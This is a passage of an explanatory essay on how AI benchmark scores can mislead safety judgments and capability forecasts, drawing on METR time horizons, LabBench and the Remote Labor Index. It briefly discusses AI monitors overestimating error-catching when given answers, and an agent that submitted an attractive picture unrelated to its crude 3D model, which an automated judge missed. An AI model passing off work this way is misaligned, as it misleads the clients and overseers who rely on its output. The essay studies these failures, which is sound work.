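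Compensation causes a third problem when people rely on a model to keep them safe. The strong ability that substitutes for a missing one may work throughout the test but fail in use. The danger here is that the model is less able than its score suggests, whereas in false reassurance it is more able.

The COVID-19 detector that DeGrave and colleagues studied was less accurate on X-rays from Spain than on X-rays from its own dataset. It still gave a prediction for every X-ray, so a hospital that relied on the original test result would have had no warning from the program that its accuracy had dropped.

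Suppose a hospital uses a program to screen 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. In testing, the program found 95% of the ill patients and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. At this hospital, it finds only 70% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 30% of the others.

| | Expected from the test | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 95 | 70 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 30 |
| Healthy people flagged | 45 | 270 |
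| Share of flagged people who are ill | 68% | 21% |

Doctors might eventually notice the extra false alarms. They would have more trouble noticing the missed patients, because people the program has cleared may get no follow-up. A trial at the hospital would have to examine some of those people as well.

The dementia classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on silent stretches of recordings could fail in a similar way. It probably relied on differences in background noise. A clinic that recorded everyone in the same room with the same microphone would remove most of those differences, so more careful recording could make the classifier perform worse.

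The wording of a test can also make up for an ability the model lacks. The writer of a medical exam question chooses which symptoms to include, but a real patient may mention the wrong ones and leave out the one that matters. Beginners in a laboratory also have trouble telling which details to mention. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models were much worse at handling low-quality prompts than the 2026 models. Testing the older models with an expert's well-worded questions could therefore have hidden how badly they handled questions from ordinary users.

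AI monitors, which developers use to check other models' work, can also fail this way. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, monitors caught more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers when they had the right answer. Developers who give monitors the answers during testing may therefore overestimate how well the monitors will check work on problems nobody has solved yet.

### What evaluators do now

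Some evaluators now build tests from the messy evidence people encounter at work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that give agents raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI argues that benchmarks made from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out this ambiguity.

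Other researchers test practical decisions separately from knowledge. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, built 20 tasks from the private records of real laboratories. An agent receives everything that was available when the laboratory had to decide what to do next, but not the decision itself. It must commit to a next step, and graders use 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria to compare its choice with what the laboratory did.

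GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They seemed to have the necessary knowledge, because one-sentence hints got them to use it. They could have scored high on an ordinary question-and-answer test, which would not have revealed that they often failed to use what they knew.

The hints help evaluators estimate how easily someone could fill the gap. An expert who already suspects the answer could supply the missing sentence in seconds, while a beginner probably could not. The weakness may therefore be somewhat reassuring when the user is a beginner, but hardly reassuring when the user is an expert.

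The LabBench scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of laboratory decisions, because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that an AI solver passed too easily. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Astra's score has a margin of error of about seven points either way. An agent could also lose marks for a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose.

After a trial, evaluators can also look for the point at which people failed, as SecureBio and RAND did with the notebooks. The final count, 4 successes against 5, could not show whether people failed because of bad advice or poor manual skill. The difference matters for predicting future risk because a better model can correct bad advice but may do little to improve manual skill.

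METR has begun to assess whole companies as well as individual models. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual check when a company releases a model. METR also examined what the companies' internal agents could do and found that they were already doing significant engineering work. This approach is more likely to catch substitutes for a missing ability, because the agents work with the company's real tools and staff. Repeating the assessment also helps because safety arguments based on what a model can't do soon go out of date.

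Outside evaluators can do this only with enough access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data, although it could still redact non-public information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

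## Errors in forecasts

Forecasters often predict what future AI models will be able to do by extending a line through past test scores. If one ability can stand in for another on those tests, scores can rise quickly while the ability that a job depends on improves slowly.

Suppose a model succeeds by language 90% of the time and by vision 50% of the time, and a year later the figures are 99% and 60%. Assume that success by one is independent of success by the other.

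| | Formula | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, l | | 90% | 99% |
| Vision, v | | 50% | 60% |
| Test that either ability can pass | 1 − (1 − l)(1 − v) | 95% | 99.6% |
| Job that needs both | l × v | 45% | 59% |

The model's error rate on the test falls from 5% to 0.4% in a year, but it would still fail at the job about two times in five. A forecaster who saw only the test might conclude that AI was about to take over the job. Nearly all of the improvement on the test comes from language, and the score would have reached 99.5% even if vision had stayed at 50%. Perfect language would still not raise success at the job above 60%.

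The test score was already 95% at the start, but for the success rate on the job to reach 95% with language at 99%, vision has to reach 96%. That takes about three and a half more years if vision keeps gaining 10 points a year, and nearly seven if its log-odds keep rising by the same amount each year.

A forecaster who knows about the weak vision can make the opposite mistake and put the date too late. If a better image encoder raised vision to 95%, success at the job would rise from 59% to 94%, while the test score would hardly change. Or someone might change the software so that the model can do the job by typing commands, which requires only language. Success would then rise to 99% with no change to the model.

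### Mathematics came decades early

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median estimate was about 2054, but AI solved one of the seven in September 2026.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared this and other forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

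Todd's own forecasts were too slow as well. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights.

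That is the error of assuming that a missing ability will block progress. The survey's figures give dates but no reasons, so we can't tell how many of the researchers made the same assumption. Some people did think it absurd that AI would make such advances. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted them in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Both men helped write the AGI definition that came out a few months later.

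Models seem to have gained one missing ability in mathematics and succeeded without another. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) recalls asking Anthropic's chief executive two years earlier why models that knew so much about so many fields could not connect ideas from them to make discoveries. Models now do this in mathematics on a large scale. But Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability.

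Todd gives another reason for his slow forecasts, unrelated to missing abilities. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the increase is 0.71 from 2% to 4%, 0.81 from 10% to 20%, and only 0.20 from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who counts percentage points will therefore tend to underestimate progress from a low score.

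### Trends in different kinds of work

METR measures progress with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a human professional. A model with a horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

P = s(β · log₂(h/t))

Here s is the logistic function from item response theory, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks β is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

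Those tasks all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and, with a different calculation, to Tesla's self-driving software.

| Kind of work | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubles every 2–6 months |
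| Visual computer use | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubles about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful, since longer videos are hardly any harder | |

In visual computer use, a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. If a model's horizon is 100 minutes for software and 50 times shorter for computer use, it manages only two-minute tasks on screen. Closing that gap takes 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, and METR also put the lag at about two years. A forecaster who applied the software horizon to office work would have predicted that ability about two years too early. Dismissing computer use because of the two-minute horizon would also have been a mistake, since that horizon was growing just as fast.

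Poor vision can't fully explain why models did badly on the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. It is a plausible cause on OSWorld, where inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of failures, but on WebArena models can read a web page's structure as text.

METR's estimate for OSWorld is rough because METR had only overall scores and had to assume a value for β. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate. The horizon for self-driving was still growing exponentially, but it was falling further behind the horizon for software.

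Computer use has improved a good deal since then. Epoch AI earlier reported that people scored about 73% on OSWorld and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best systems scored a little over 40%. On a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports a score of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75 minutes over each task, and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which needed only about 40. The two versions are different tests, so the new score doesn't show that models have matched people, but it makes stagnation look unlikely.

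METR's later page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still reports the main finding of similar exponential trends at very different levels. It adds that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours. An experienced employee would get further in that time because they have built up months of knowledge about the job, which a model without lasting memory lacks.

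### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures finished work instead of separate skills. It gives AI agents 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

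When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects) by the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% (99 projects) for Fable 5.2. The sampling error on the latest figure is about six points either way, much smaller than the rise.

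Some of the rise comes from the software around the models. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The summer results don't include older models in the new set-up, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the model.

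On the same benchmark, a hidden gap inflated a trend. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the researchers built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
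| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One project asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this. The Center for AI Safety argues that the judge fails because, like the agents it grades, it is weak at operating professional software.

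Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best automation rate doubled about every 3.2 months. The judge overestimated the two newer models' rates by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9, so a forecast based on its scores would have been four or five months early. If the rate had doubled only every 20 months, as in self-driving, the same overestimate would have made the forecast at least two years early. No published forecast seems to have relied on the judge, since the human verdicts came out alongside its scores. The judge also ranked the models almost correctly, so it would still have been useful for comparing them.

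### What the rise implies about missing abilities

Anyone who predicted in October 2025 that gaps in models' abilities would keep them near zero on such projects for years was wrong, because a model can finish a lot of paid work without closing every gap.

It is less clear which missing abilities had caused the early failures. Of those failures, 45.6% involved amateurish quality, 35.7% incomplete work, 17.6% corrupt or unusable files and 14.8% inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some had more than one problem. Better software and a persistent critic can prevent a missing file or a truncated video without giving the model any new ability, but fixing amateurish 3D work may require better vision. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and without a breakdown of the 99 recent successes we can't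 tell how many required good vision. In the summer, Fable 5's work on three showcase projects (a ring, an animated advertisement and the bathroom) was much better than earlier models' but still not good enough for a client.

A project's length was a poor guide to whether models would fail, because success rates did not drop as the time a professional needed went up. The time horizon therefore doesn't work for this benchmark. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, even when a professional could do it quickly. This is what one would expect if success depended more on which abilities a project needs than on how long it takes.

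The index provides almost no evidence about lasting memory. Each project comes with a brief and all the necessary files, and the benchmark excludes work that involves talking to clients or judging results over a long period. A model that forgot everything between projects could still score 100%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks in this and two other benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

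Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where they have to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

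A model can score 65% and still never meet the standard. The score gives partial credit, so good parts make up for bad ones, while an employer may reject a report over one serious mistake. If a task had ten essential requirements and a model met each of them 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. The pass rate could also rise suddenly, because a model that met each requirement 95% of the time would meet all ten 60% of the time.

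Nobody can yet tell from the Remote Labor Index whether a missing ability will later stop the best score from rising. If its log-odds kept climbing at their average rate since October 2025, the best score would pass 90% in about ten months. But if 30% of the projects need something that models can't learn soon, the score would level off at 70%, and the curve up to now would look much the same.

### What forecasters think is missing

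Forecasters who agree that models have serious gaps in their abilities still predict dates that differ by a decade or more. They disagree about whether a gap has to close before AI can speed up its own development.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What is in short supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025 | A full AGI score is unlikely within a year | Lasting memory above all, and visual reasoning |
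| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | The ability to learn on the job |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | More than 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Efficient learning from limited data, but not for long |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same; full automation by 2040 (median) | Computing power and data |

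Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and they think weak visual reasoning limits how well agents can use computers. They also list made-up answers, abstract reasoning and intuitive physics among the problems researchers must solve before AGI.

Patel long held a similar view. He estimated a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the notes to an earlier Limitless Podcast episode. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

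Patel changed his mind even though he still says, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "it can't be my video editor". He argues that AI research doesn't require the ability to learn on the job, because much of it consists of well-defined problems with measurable results, as in mathematics. Once AI does that research, in his view, it can produce models that do have this ability.

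Cindy Wu objects on the social network X that most of the difficulty is choosing a measure that models can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But that measure can keep improving while vision stays poor, as with the banana caption. He also suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, which is a stronger test because the model can't remember the game.

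If AI can't do some part of the research, even a small part, that limits the speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast but can't help with the rest. The project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it goes about five times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take ten days. Patel's forecast therefore holds only if the part left to humans is small or keeps shrinking. The evidence he cites falls well short of that so far. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development on AI, and METR found that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

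Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the speed-up for a different reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the main disagreement is about whether better AI could keep improving AI with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could. So a model with perfect memory and vision would not by itself remove his objection, since its experiments would still have to wait for chips.

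Erdil also seems to have moved towards earlier dates, judging by the title of a 2025 podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. One argument in the episode was that the Industrial Revolution needed simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower, and that very capable AI would likewise be only one part of a larger change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, similarly argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Both arguments concern conditions outside the models, so they could hold even if the models gained every ability they now lack.

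Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accepts that current models need far too much data but expects this weakness to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil also makes bold predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online store for video games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Steam games would be a good test of whether models still depend on remembering a game, provided the testers include new releases.

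### The prediction about a full AGI score

The October 2025 expectation that no model would reach a full AGI score within a year was almost certainly correct. Nobody has published official scores for newer models, but a full score requires all ten abilities, and models clearly fell short on two. Models with fixed weights still had no lasting memory without outside tools, and in October 2026 the best model scored far below people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of understanding photographs and videos.

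That was a cautious prediction, though, and its success doesn't show that the missing abilities held back other progress. During the same period, AI solved a Millennium problem, and the number of freelance projects it completed acceptably rose from 6 to 99. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves written that their score does not directly predict automation, and that strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. One kind they list is AI that can carry out all the research needed to build its successors, so Patel's scenario could come true while the AGI score was still well below 100%.
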